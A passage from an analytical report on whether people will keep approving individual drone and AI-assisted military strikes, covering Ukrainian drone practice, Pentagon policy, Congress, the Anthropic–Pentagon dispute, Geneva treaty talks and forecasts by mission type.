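An army that wants its pilots to keep control until impact can connect them to their drones by cable. Both sides fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the commands, so radio jamming can't interrupt them, and the pilot can steer the drone away at the last moment if someone walks into view. The fibre adds weight, may snag or break, and limits the drone's range.

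Fibre-optic drones could also help measure what is lost when terminal guidance replaces the pilot at the end of an attack. Their pilots can see the target throughout, so an army could count how often they call off an attack in the last 40 seconds because the scene has changed. Approving attacks a little earlier would put civilians at much less risk if that happens once in a thousand attacks than if it happens once in twenty. Neither army has published such a count, and a low one might mean only that pilots don't look for civilians.

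At longer range, satellites can keep the pilot connected to the drone. The head of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, says his units need an average of three drones to destroy even the best-defended target wherever the Starlink satellite network reaches in Crimea (AP's *Ukraine’s push to cripple Russia in Crimea is just getting started* (2026)). This is a commander's claim, and he mixes different warheads and drones to get that result. According to Dnes.bg, steep dives and sharp turns sometimes break the Hornet's Starlink link, so even a drone that communicates by satellite may need terminal guidance for the last part of its flight.

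Fibre-optic and satellite links weaken the argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary, but they don't make approval easier when one person has too many drones to watch.

### How many drones can one person direct?

Approving attacks is a small part of the work of using drones, even when an army uses millions of them a year. If Ukraine used 6.5 million drones a year, it would launch about 17,800 a day. Approving an attack by every one of them would take about 49 hours of work a day at ten seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take about 1,480 hours, or 185 eight-hour shifts spread across the whole army. Piloting the drones takes far more people because pilots must also prepare, move and wait.

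The main difficulty is approving attacks when many drones need a decision at once. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle "fan-out". If each machine can work alone for a time *A* and then needs attention for a time *B*, fan-out is about *A*/*B* + 1. By this estimate, one person can manage 11 drones that each fly alone for ten minutes and then need one minute of attention. If the approver needs five minutes to check for civilians, the number falls to three.

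Even that assumes that the drones need approval at different times. If six arrive together and each decision takes a minute, the last waits five minutes. A small drone's battery may not last that long, and the target may leave. An army could send the drones at intervals, but then the enemy could shoot at them one at a time. This problem is probably the strongest reason to give up single-target approval in a mass attack.

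DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best-known trial with large numbers of robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one commander's workload during exercises at an American urban training site. The commander completed the missions with a swarm of 100 air and ground robots, although the estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. But the commander gave tasks to groups of robots and did not have to decide whether a hundred separate attacks were lawful, so the trial does not show that one person can check a hundred targets.

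Combat in Ukraine had not reached that stage in the period CSIS studied. Swarms whose drones communicate, make decisions and adapt together existed only in small experiments. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and aerial drones and no infantry. It was the first fully unmanned operation of its kind, but people still controlled the machines remotely.

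Ukraine wants one person to run several systems, partly because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Terminal guidance helps because pilots no longer have to fly the hardest part by hand, and it makes them easier to train. CSIS reports that learning to use the autonomous features can take between 30 minutes and a day. The army could therefore train more approvers, but half an hour spent learning the controls is hardly enough to teach them to recognise an ambulance from above in bad light.

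### What approving a group means in practice

An order approving an attack on a group of targets would need to specify which vehicles or buildings are in the group, where the drones may attack, when the approval expires, and what the drones must do if the scene no longer matches the order. Someone should look at every target and the ground between them before the order is given.

Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation of June 2025 shows the conditions in which this works well. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that Ukrainian forces hid drones in trucks near Russian air bases, one of them 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. Remote pilots launched them at parked aircraft. Ukraine claimed 41 hits. It said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated when the drones detected their targets.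 The planners could study the bases beforehand, military aircraft are easy to tell from civilian objects, and few civilians are likely to be near a bomber.

When attacks near homes are approved as a group, the risk to civilians grows with the number of targets. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a civilian comes within range of any one target between approval and impact. Most commanders might accept that risk for a single target. For 40 targets, if the chances are independent, the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. An officer who would approve each attack separately might refuse to approve all 40 together if she saw that figure.

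Jamming makes this worse, because drones that divide up targets have to communicate with one another. If the jammer breaks those links too, several drones may attack the same truck, or an order to stop may reach only some of them. Operators could avoid this by assigning every drone a fixed target before launch. A person could then still approve each target, but the swarm would lose much of its flexibility.

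### Why air defence accepted supervision

Supervision became normal in air defence decades ago because missiles can arrive within seconds, and a ship could be lost while waiting for approval to fire. The targets are machines, and a missile flying straight at a warship is easier to recognise than a combatant in a street. At sea, few civilians are usually within the area the ship's guns can fire into, and the crew knows where that area is and can switch the guns off.

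These conditions make approval less useful as well as leaving less time for it. Even with a minute to examine an incoming missile, a person would seldom find a reason not to shoot it down. But the exceptions are serious. Radar may mistake an airliner or a friendly aircraft for a threat, as happened to Patriot crews in Iraq, and wreckage from a successful interception may fall on a town.

Slower targets leave more time for human approval. A Shahed-type attack drone flies at about 50 metres a second, so it takes eight minutes to cover the 24 kilometres that the fastest missiles cover in 14 seconds. In a Ukrainian demonstration described by The Lowdown Blog (2026), a pilot flew an interceptor drone towards a decoy until he could see its shape clearly. He then ordered the software to follow it, let go of the controls, and pressed a button for the final attack when the interceptor was close. Fedorov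 said another system had automated 95 per cent of the process but still needed an operator to select the target and authorise the engagement before the software took over.

So even in air defence, Ukraine's newer interceptors still require human approval. It came at the end of the flight in the demonstration, but comes near the beginning in Fedorov's account. A raid by hundreds of drones could make approval harder under either arrangement, but the defenders would have minutes to divide the targets among several operators.

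The precedent is therefore a poor guide to attacks on land. A truck beside a block of flats is a machine, but it may be civilian, people live next to it, and it usually poses no immediate threat to the commander deciding whether to attack it.

### The missions this evidence covers

The evidence is best for short-range attacks on vehicles and positions near a front that most civilians have left. Heavy jamming there has mainly led operators to give approval earlier in the flight. Drones that search for their own targets exist, but there is no sign that they have replaced those whose targets a person chooses.

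Human approval is less certain to survive in attacks on supply routes farther back. The distances are greater, civilian vehicles use the same roads, and published accounts disagree about what the operator sees before a Hornet attacks. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without contact could endanger civilians or friendly troops. He expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, though partly to guide the drone to an area where it then searches by itself. Under his forecast, operators could remain even if they no longer approve each target.

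The war in Ukraine provides little evidence about attacks in cities by an army that is trying to protect the residents. Zaporizhzhia is the only documented case of civilian deaths from this kind of Russian drone, and the Russians had chosen a petrol station as the target. The case shows that such an attack can go badly wrong, but not how often, or how a more careful force would use the same software. In planned missile strikes like those on Iran, people can approve a fixed target before launch, so jamming during the flight doesn't stop them from deciding.

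No one has tested these arrangements in a war between large navies or against swarms of hundreds of cooperating drones. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be "fully or partially removed" from decisions on engaging targets, according to *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* from Euromaidan Press. A pilot who picks a tank and then loses contact with the drone has arguably been partially removed already. For full removal to become normal, armies would need to trust software to find the right target as well as follow it. The hit rates from Ukraine mostly measure how well the software follows a target.

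## Will law, policy and suppliers require approval?

Commanders who trusted software to find the right target would still need permission to let it attack by itself. No treaty or American statute requires a person to approve each attack. The law of armed conflict does not specify how soon before a strike someone must verify the target and weigh the risk to civilians, or how many strikes one decision may cover. The more specific limits on American forces come from Pentagon policy and from contracts with AI companies. President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the policy, and the Pentagon wants to remove such limits from the contracts.

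### What "appropriate" leaves open

Directive 3000.09 says weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement depends largely on the meaning of "appropriate", which a 2018 government white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service calls "a flexible term". The right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

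One commander might send a weapon to look for warships of a certain class in a stretch of sea that she has just checked for other traffic. Another might send a weapon to look for rocket launchers in a town, where it may find a launcher truck beside a block of flats. Both would have exercised judgement before the launch. The directive requires both to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but no clause obliges the second commander to look at the truck before the weapon hits it. One lawyer could tell her that judgement near homes is appropriate only if somebody looks at the target first, while another could tell her that choosing the district and the hour was enough.

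Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani lean towards the stricter reading in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They write that commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene and override a weapon. This goes further than the Congressional Research Service, which accepts that a person may launch the weapon and leave it to work alone. However, Mako and Al-Thani suggest that an anti-drone defence under heavy attack may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it looks for a target) over a crowded city.

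Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and Horowitz both contradict this. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, it is also a common mistake, inside and outside the Pentagon, to believe that the directive bans certain weapons.

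These misreadings may help approval last, because engineers and officers who think the rules require it will keep designing for it. But they also make approval easier to lose. The Pentagon could field a weapon that finds its own targets under the existing policy, which its officials cite as proof that a human is always in the loop.

The directive also permits sales of autonomous weapons to other countries if the sales pass the usual export checks, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. A foreign army that bought one would follow its own rules on approval.

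### The revision due in September

On 5 June 2026, Trump set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. It passed on 3 September, and no new version is publicly known. The law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but does not require him to tell the public. The Pentagon approved its April targeting doctrine without announcing it, so it could also have updated the directive without an announcement.

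The order came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In it Trump tells them to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure their AI is reliable and controllable. He complains that America's competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He does not tell them in the memorandum to keep or drop the judgement standard, and he does not mention approving attacks.

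Its definition of "controllability" may be the best clue to what a new directive would require. A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who watches a swarm of drones and can press a stop button is able to do that without approving any attack, and so is an engineer who studies yesterday's strikes and changes the settings for tomorrow. A directive based on this definition alone would require supervision at most, though its drafters could require more.

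Trump also ordered an annual review of the directive, which, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Reviews could loosen the rules after a quiet year or tighten them after an accident. A company that needs four years to develop a weapon cannot know what the rules will be when it finishes, but it can be fairly confident that every version will allow a weapon that waits for human approval. This gives companies another reason to build approval in.

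Senator Ruben Gallego doubts that 90 days was long enough to think the changes through. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon to explain by 26 June how the new directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that such incidents could lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights, and that an enemy might provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Because this argument for caution doesn't rest on concern for foreign civilians, it may be more persuasive to officials who find the humanitarian case unconvincing. However, it supports better testing more directly than it supports human approval, since Patriot crews shot at friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were in charge of every launcher.

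### What Congress may add

So far Congress has mostly asked for information. Until 2029 the Pentagon must report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and a more recent law requires it to tell Congress whenever it waives the senior review. Members can use this information to ask questions or cut funds, but the reporting requirements do not themselves block a weapon. The public learns little from the process. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

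The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June, in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write both the review process and the judgement standard into law and specify what the standard requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and switch to manual control, and they would need adequate data to monitor it. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would record failures and near misses in a central repository.

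The records would partly satisfy critics of nominal approval, because investigators could use them to reconstruct why a program had proposed a building as a target. But nothing on Liang's list requires a person to approve an attack. One operator with a screen, a stop button and a manual mode could meet its requirements while the weapons chose their own targets.

The draft might be harder to satisfy for some weapons that have human approval than for some that don't. A pilot who has marked a tank and then lost the radio link can no longer supervise the drone or shut it down, so on a strict reading she would fail the test even though she chose the target. A supervisor who chose no target but kept the connection would pass. Much would depend on which systems the final law covers and whether control before launch counts, and drafters who want human approval would have to require it explicitly.

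The committee's draft contains one outright prohibition, which would forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill.

The committee also supports autonomous weapons, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A separate section, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". These skills matter for human approval because people who are good at a task are better at resisting wrong advice. An analyst who has stopped identifying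 vehicles by eye will gradually get worse at checking the software that does it for her.

The House version is shorter. Its section 1513, "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", would require the Pentagon to revise its own directive. Liang finds that the Pentagon would consider many of the same issues but decide more of the answers itself.

Neither version is law. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, largely along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). A week earlier, an attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed. *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills will expire if Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027.

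Democrats won both chambers in November, which improved the prospects of the stricter text even if this bill fails. Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his fellow Democrat Chris Coons introduced the bill from which the committee took most of its language on autonomy. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language, so it has some support in both parties. But Trump could veto a later bill, and Reed's text would still allow attacks that no person had individually approved.

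### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Suppliers can limit what armed forces do with their products, and Anthropic tried to do so in early 2026. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, some officials worried that the company might object to particular missions. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Hegseth had ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

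Anthropic was reportedly willing to change its terms for the Pentagon, except that it would not allow Claude to be part of mass surveillance inside the United States or to power fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. Because he objected to the models' reliability and not to the weapons on principle, Anthropic could drop this restriction when the models improve. It never promised that it would always require human approval.

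Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security, bar defence contractors and suppliers from working with it, and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the orders in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but a federal appeals court in Washington denied its request for a stay on 8 April. According to the Congressional Research Service, that refusal undid the injunction. The underlying cases were still undecided on 21 April.

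The dispute then shaped general policy. In the June memorandum, Trump required agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy. Exceptions may last up to a year. The rules might still allow a restriction in a company's terms of use, because the wording alone does not disable a system. But a company that enforced the restriction by cutting off access would be doing what the memorandum is meant to prevent.

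Both sides had a serious argument. Commanders cannot plan a campaign around a tool that a private firm may withdraw halfway through, and voters did not choose Amodei to decide how their army fights. But the supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a buyer should want an honest warning that a product is unfit for a purpose. The supplier could give that warning, and the customer could take it seriously, without the supplier having a veto. The Pentagon's response makes it riskier for suppliers to give such warnings in future.

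Mako and Al-Thani report that OpenAI's agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. If that means Directive 3000.09, the term does little to protect human approval, because the directive doesn't require approval for each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The protection would be stronger if the contract kept to the policy in force at signing instead of following later revisions. Google and xAI held contracts of the same size as OpenAI's, and Hegseth's order applied to suppliers in general, so a company that wanted firmer terms would have had to negotiate against that order.

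All this concerned a use that may not yet exist, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. American forces did have Claude inside Maven when the Iran war began, the day after Trump's order. Anthropic's two exceptions did not apply to Claude's work on targets, because people approved the attacks.

### A treaty about weapons, or about control

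Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A group of governmental experts took over the talks in 2017. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The Congressional Research Service reports that international talks have not produced an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) and its fellow campaigners define autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". The Pentagon's definition is similar. Under either definition, a drone that searches a road for trucks and attacks them on its own is an autonomous weapon, while a program that suggests a truck to an officer is not. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a drone whose pilot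 marks one car but whose software then locks on to the car beside it.

States disagree more sharply about control. At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which would apply from a weapon's design to its use. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute article.

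The two phrases would produce different results in the same attack. Suppose an officer checks a road carefully, sees only military traffic and launches a weapon that will look for trucks there for an hour. After forty minutes, a bus full of families joins the road, and the weapon misidentifies it as a truck. The officer acted in good faith and with care, so she could meet the American standard, but she had control only if she could see the bus and call the weapon back. "Good faith" and "care" describe how she decided to launch. A state that wants approval to remain close to the moment of impact therefore needs the word "control", or another word about what the officer can still change.

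American diplomats resist it partly because, they argue, existing law already demands human judgement about targets, proportionality and precautions. They also argue that fixed standards could handicap a force against enemies who accept none, and that commanders and operators stay responsible whatever the machine does. The point about existing law is correct, but the law does not set the hour or the distance, so the officer on the road still has no answer. The worry about enemies is a reason to want Russia and China in a treaty as well as a reason to stay out of one. Holding commanders and operators responsible after an attack does not protect the people on the bus.

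The diplomats' best argument is that one rule cannot suit every weapon. A ship's gun firing at missiles does need different arrangements from a drone over a town. Many states in the March session had already conceded much of this by asking for "context-appropriate" control. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the obligation should be binding, and whether a person must be able to affect the weapon after launching it.

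According to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews, 163 states, a large majority, called in October for the negotiation of an instrument. They did so through a resolution of the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Such a resolution puts political pressure on governments but does not oblige them to change a weapon or an order.

The treaty's members met from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, which takes place every five years. The expert group had given them a report with "elements for an instrument". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan outlet relaying Reuters. (China had called in 2018 for a ban on using fully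 autonomous weapons, but had described them very narrowly.)

The conference ended in a compromise. Over the next two years the expert group is to develop an instrument, possibly a binding protocol, and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Both views are fair, because the members agreed for the first time to write an instrument rather than only discuss one, but the countries that opposed binding rules can still refuse them in 2028.

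The figure of 163 states is therefore a poor guide to what Geneva is likely to produce, because the General Assembly can adopt a text over the objections of a few powerful states and the treaty's members cannot. Willing governments could avoid that veto by negotiating elsewhere, as they did over anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. But the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons might not join, just as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine treaty. A new treaty could still influence allies that fight alongside American forces and share their software.

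No international rule is likely to force the largest armed forces to keep human approval in the few years that matter for this forecast. A non-binding instrument in 2028 might still affect what they are willing to do openly, because ministers dislike explaining why their army ignores a text they have just endorsed. The United States has already tried a non-binding agreement, its 2023 political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

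### The software these rules leave alone

American policy, Anthropic's refusal and the Geneva talks all treat weapons that attack without human approval as a separate category. The table shows how each applies to three systems.

| System | Senior Pentagon review | Anthropic's refusal, if the system runs on Claude | A treaty on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks targets and an officer approves each one | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably would not apply |
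| A drone follows a truck that its pilot has marked | Does not normally apply | Does not apply | Probably would not apply |
| A drone searches a town for trucks and attacks them | Applies, unless the Pentagon waives it | Applies | Probably would apply |

A company that builds the searching drone can avoid most of these difficulties by making the drone wait for a pilot's approval. The rules therefore favour approval, and would favour it more strongly if the Geneva talks produced a binding treaty. But they don't cover what the pilot or officer sees or how long either has to decide. If only the rules for autonomous weapons became much stricter, armed forces might put even more effort into software that proposes targets and into approvals that do little more than satisfy the definition.

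In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue that AI companies set "a remarkably low bar" when they refuse to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the refusal diverts attention from the targeting tools the same companies help to build. A company can look responsible for refusing to make a weapon that nobody has yet asked it for, even while militaries use its model to select targets.

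That is somewhat harsh on Anthropic, which suffered heavily for its refusal and was at least right that the Pentagon wanted no such limit. But Shoker and Dorsey are right that safety testing has a gap. Leading AI companies largely set their own safety tests, and the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These tests do not include targeting or the law of armed conflict. New laws that make companies assess "catastrophic risks" tend to cover the same dangers.

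Testing the model alone would not be enough. A model might identify launchers well in a laboratory and still lead to bad strikes when a tired officer reads its answers on a crowded screen. Shoker and Dorsey want governments to test the whole arrangement, including the data, display, people, chain of command and pace of work, and to show before using it that it can comply with the law. They would put the burden of proof on the military, whereas outsiders now have to show that harm has occurred.

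An officer could object that nobody ever proved that a headquarters using paper maps complied perfectly with the law. If staff must prove this for a new system, they may keep using an older method that kills more civilians. It would be fairer to require a comparison with the older method, but no defence minister or company has published one for Maven.

The Pentagon has AI guidelines that apply to targeting software. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps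 to follow the tenets. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said the tenets are in "a memo" and not "a department instruction". The survey covered ten projects out of more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it can't show how common these gaps are. Six officials also reported risks in using their systems in operations, but that may be a good sign, since teams that look for problems will find some. It is harder to excuse the staffing of the division that helps to teach the guidelines, which had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

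The Pentagon also says its centre for civilian protection built a layer for Maven that shows the civilian surroundings of a target. It reported an AI assistant as well, and claimed a 97 per cent cut in the time needed to validate such information during an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently checked the claim and that faster validation need not be more accurate. The centre's staff fell from about 40 people to nine during 2025. If its tools work, they could give the person approving a strike better grounds to refuse, but no rule requires that person to use them.

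CSIS proposes treating the software that handles the process from detection to attack as a weapon system itself, and changing the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. Directive 3000.09 would then cover Maven or a similar system.

How much this would achieve depends on the new definition. If the Pentagon counted Maven as a weapon and changed nothing else, an officer would still select each target, so Maven would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. It would still have to meet the ordinary requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, which are close to what critics of nominal approval want. A definition that went further would have to account for how much of the choice the officer really makes, and its drafters would need a way to measure that.

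## The forms approval is expected to take, by type of mission

Current rules allow almost any arrangement, from a person approving one vehicle at a time to a person keeping only a veto, so armed forces will probably settle on different forms of approval for different missions. Any forecast for 2027 to 2030 rests largely on inference, because governments have published plans for software, drones and headquarters but very little about who will approve which attacks.

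### Plans that set the pace

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task on a user's behalf. These agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners in the project, and the main contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department promises that the network will not select or strike targets autonomously.

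MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the agents as human-supervised, so a person would approve each strike but only supervise the searches that lead to it. If an agent never opens the file that mentions a clinic, the commander may not know the file exists.

Hegseth announced the other big American plan, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes a headquarters that would spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed forces. It is separate from the regional command of the same name described in U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the new headquarters. In a memo of 30 November, the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set a target of 1 October 2027 for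 initial capability, Vincent reports. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

That date could slip. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it under existing law, but that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Under the memo, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

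Plans to buy and field the weapons do not depend on the command. West told senators that the Pentagon intends to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, and the Army has orders to field autonomous fires and combat vehicles faster by the 2028 financial year. The Pentagon also asked Congress for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts.

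The way the Pentagon measures success may influence whether a pilot must approve each attack. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand. If officers measure performance by targets hit per hour, a weapon that waits for approval will look worse than one that doesn't. A strike on the wrong target may even count as a success, because it is hard to tell from the air who owned a burnt-out van. West and Strasiser also want each theatre to build its own mix of systems, so commanders in Europe and the Pacific could adopt different approval practices.

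A Pentagon study of future warfare, due on 28 January 2027, should provide another clue. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the study's leaders are Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril.

NATO's closest equivalent is a planned robotic zone along its border with Russia and Belarus. The German general Thomas Lowin hopes to see it in place by the end of 2027, according to *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026). *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (AFP, 2026) reports that sensors there would detect enemy forces and activate drones and semi-autonomous combat vehicles. Only unmanned systems would operate in the zone, according to *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (Defense News, 2026).

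Human operators would keep control of targeting decisions, according to OECD's *NATO Plans AI-Assisted Drone Network to Bolster Eastern Flank Defense* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage. That could mean that a pilot approves each tank as a target, or that an officer switches on the defences and lets them choose targets from whatever crosses the border.

In Ukraine, Fedorov wanted to get drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Remote operators could still choose each target as long as their communication links worked. Fully autonomous drones would not need a link or a person to choose targets.

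Israel "banks" targets before a war in AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. There is less evidence for a forecast about China. The Pentagon's April doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI, but the passages quoted by The Straits Times do not name any Chinese programme.

### Strikes near civilians

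The forecasts below use the scale that runs from single-target approval to a veto.

| Mission | Most likely form of approval, 2027–2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strikes in populated areas | Single-target approval, often given in batches | Official promises about current systems; inference that it will last |
| Fleeting targets near civilians | Single-target approval, by more junior officers with less time | Inference, partly from published proposals to delegate |
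| Front-line attacks on vehicles and artillery | Single-target approval at short range; more class approval on supply routes and in cleared areas | Ukraine's stated aim of full autonomy; inference about the pace |
| Naval combat | Class approval for some attacks on warships; a veto for defence against missiles | Inference for attack; existing practice for defence |
| Defence against drones and missiles | A veto for missiles; approval for slow drones, except in large raids | Existing practice for missiles; inference for drones |

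Approval is most secure in planned strikes, because targets such as buildings don't move and a person can approve the attack before launch. This could remain possible even with very large numbers of targets. One European general told RUSI's researchers that he wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. At ten minutes each, approving them would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, which an alliance at war might be able to staff. European forces would need many more trained people, however. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, says NATO's targeting staff can handle only a small number of targets a day.

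Banked targets would need fresh checks before an attack, because their files may be years out of date, as the file on the school in Minab was. Commanders could make each approval expire unless someone has looked at a recent image of the target.

In a war with Russia, a commander under missile attack might approve a whole target list in one go. Governments could also keep the approval rule but let officers accept more civilian deaths, as the Israeli military reportedly did in Gaza. Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replies that focusing only on maximum lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians.

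Approval will be harder to maintain for fleeting targets, such as a launcher truck beside a block of flats. Even Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, who supports autonomous weapons, would still require approval for attacks in a city. In The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), he proposes applying three orders that air-defence crews already use to these weapons. Under "weapons hold", a crew fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows attacks on anything positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows attacks on anything not positively identified as friendly. Thibeau would put an autonomous weapon in downtown Tehran under weapons hold, so a person would have to authorise each attack.

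The approver's rank and the time allowed for the decision are more likely to change than the rule. JAPCC suggests delegating authority to the lowest appropriate level. A captain close to the target can decide faster than a distant headquarters and may know the street. But she has fewer people to consult, and the launcher may be firing at her own soldiers. Heavy losses to mobile launchers could lead commanders to try class approval in some districts. If investigators traced a terrible strike to a hurried captain, authority might return to higher ranks.

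### At the front, at sea and in the air

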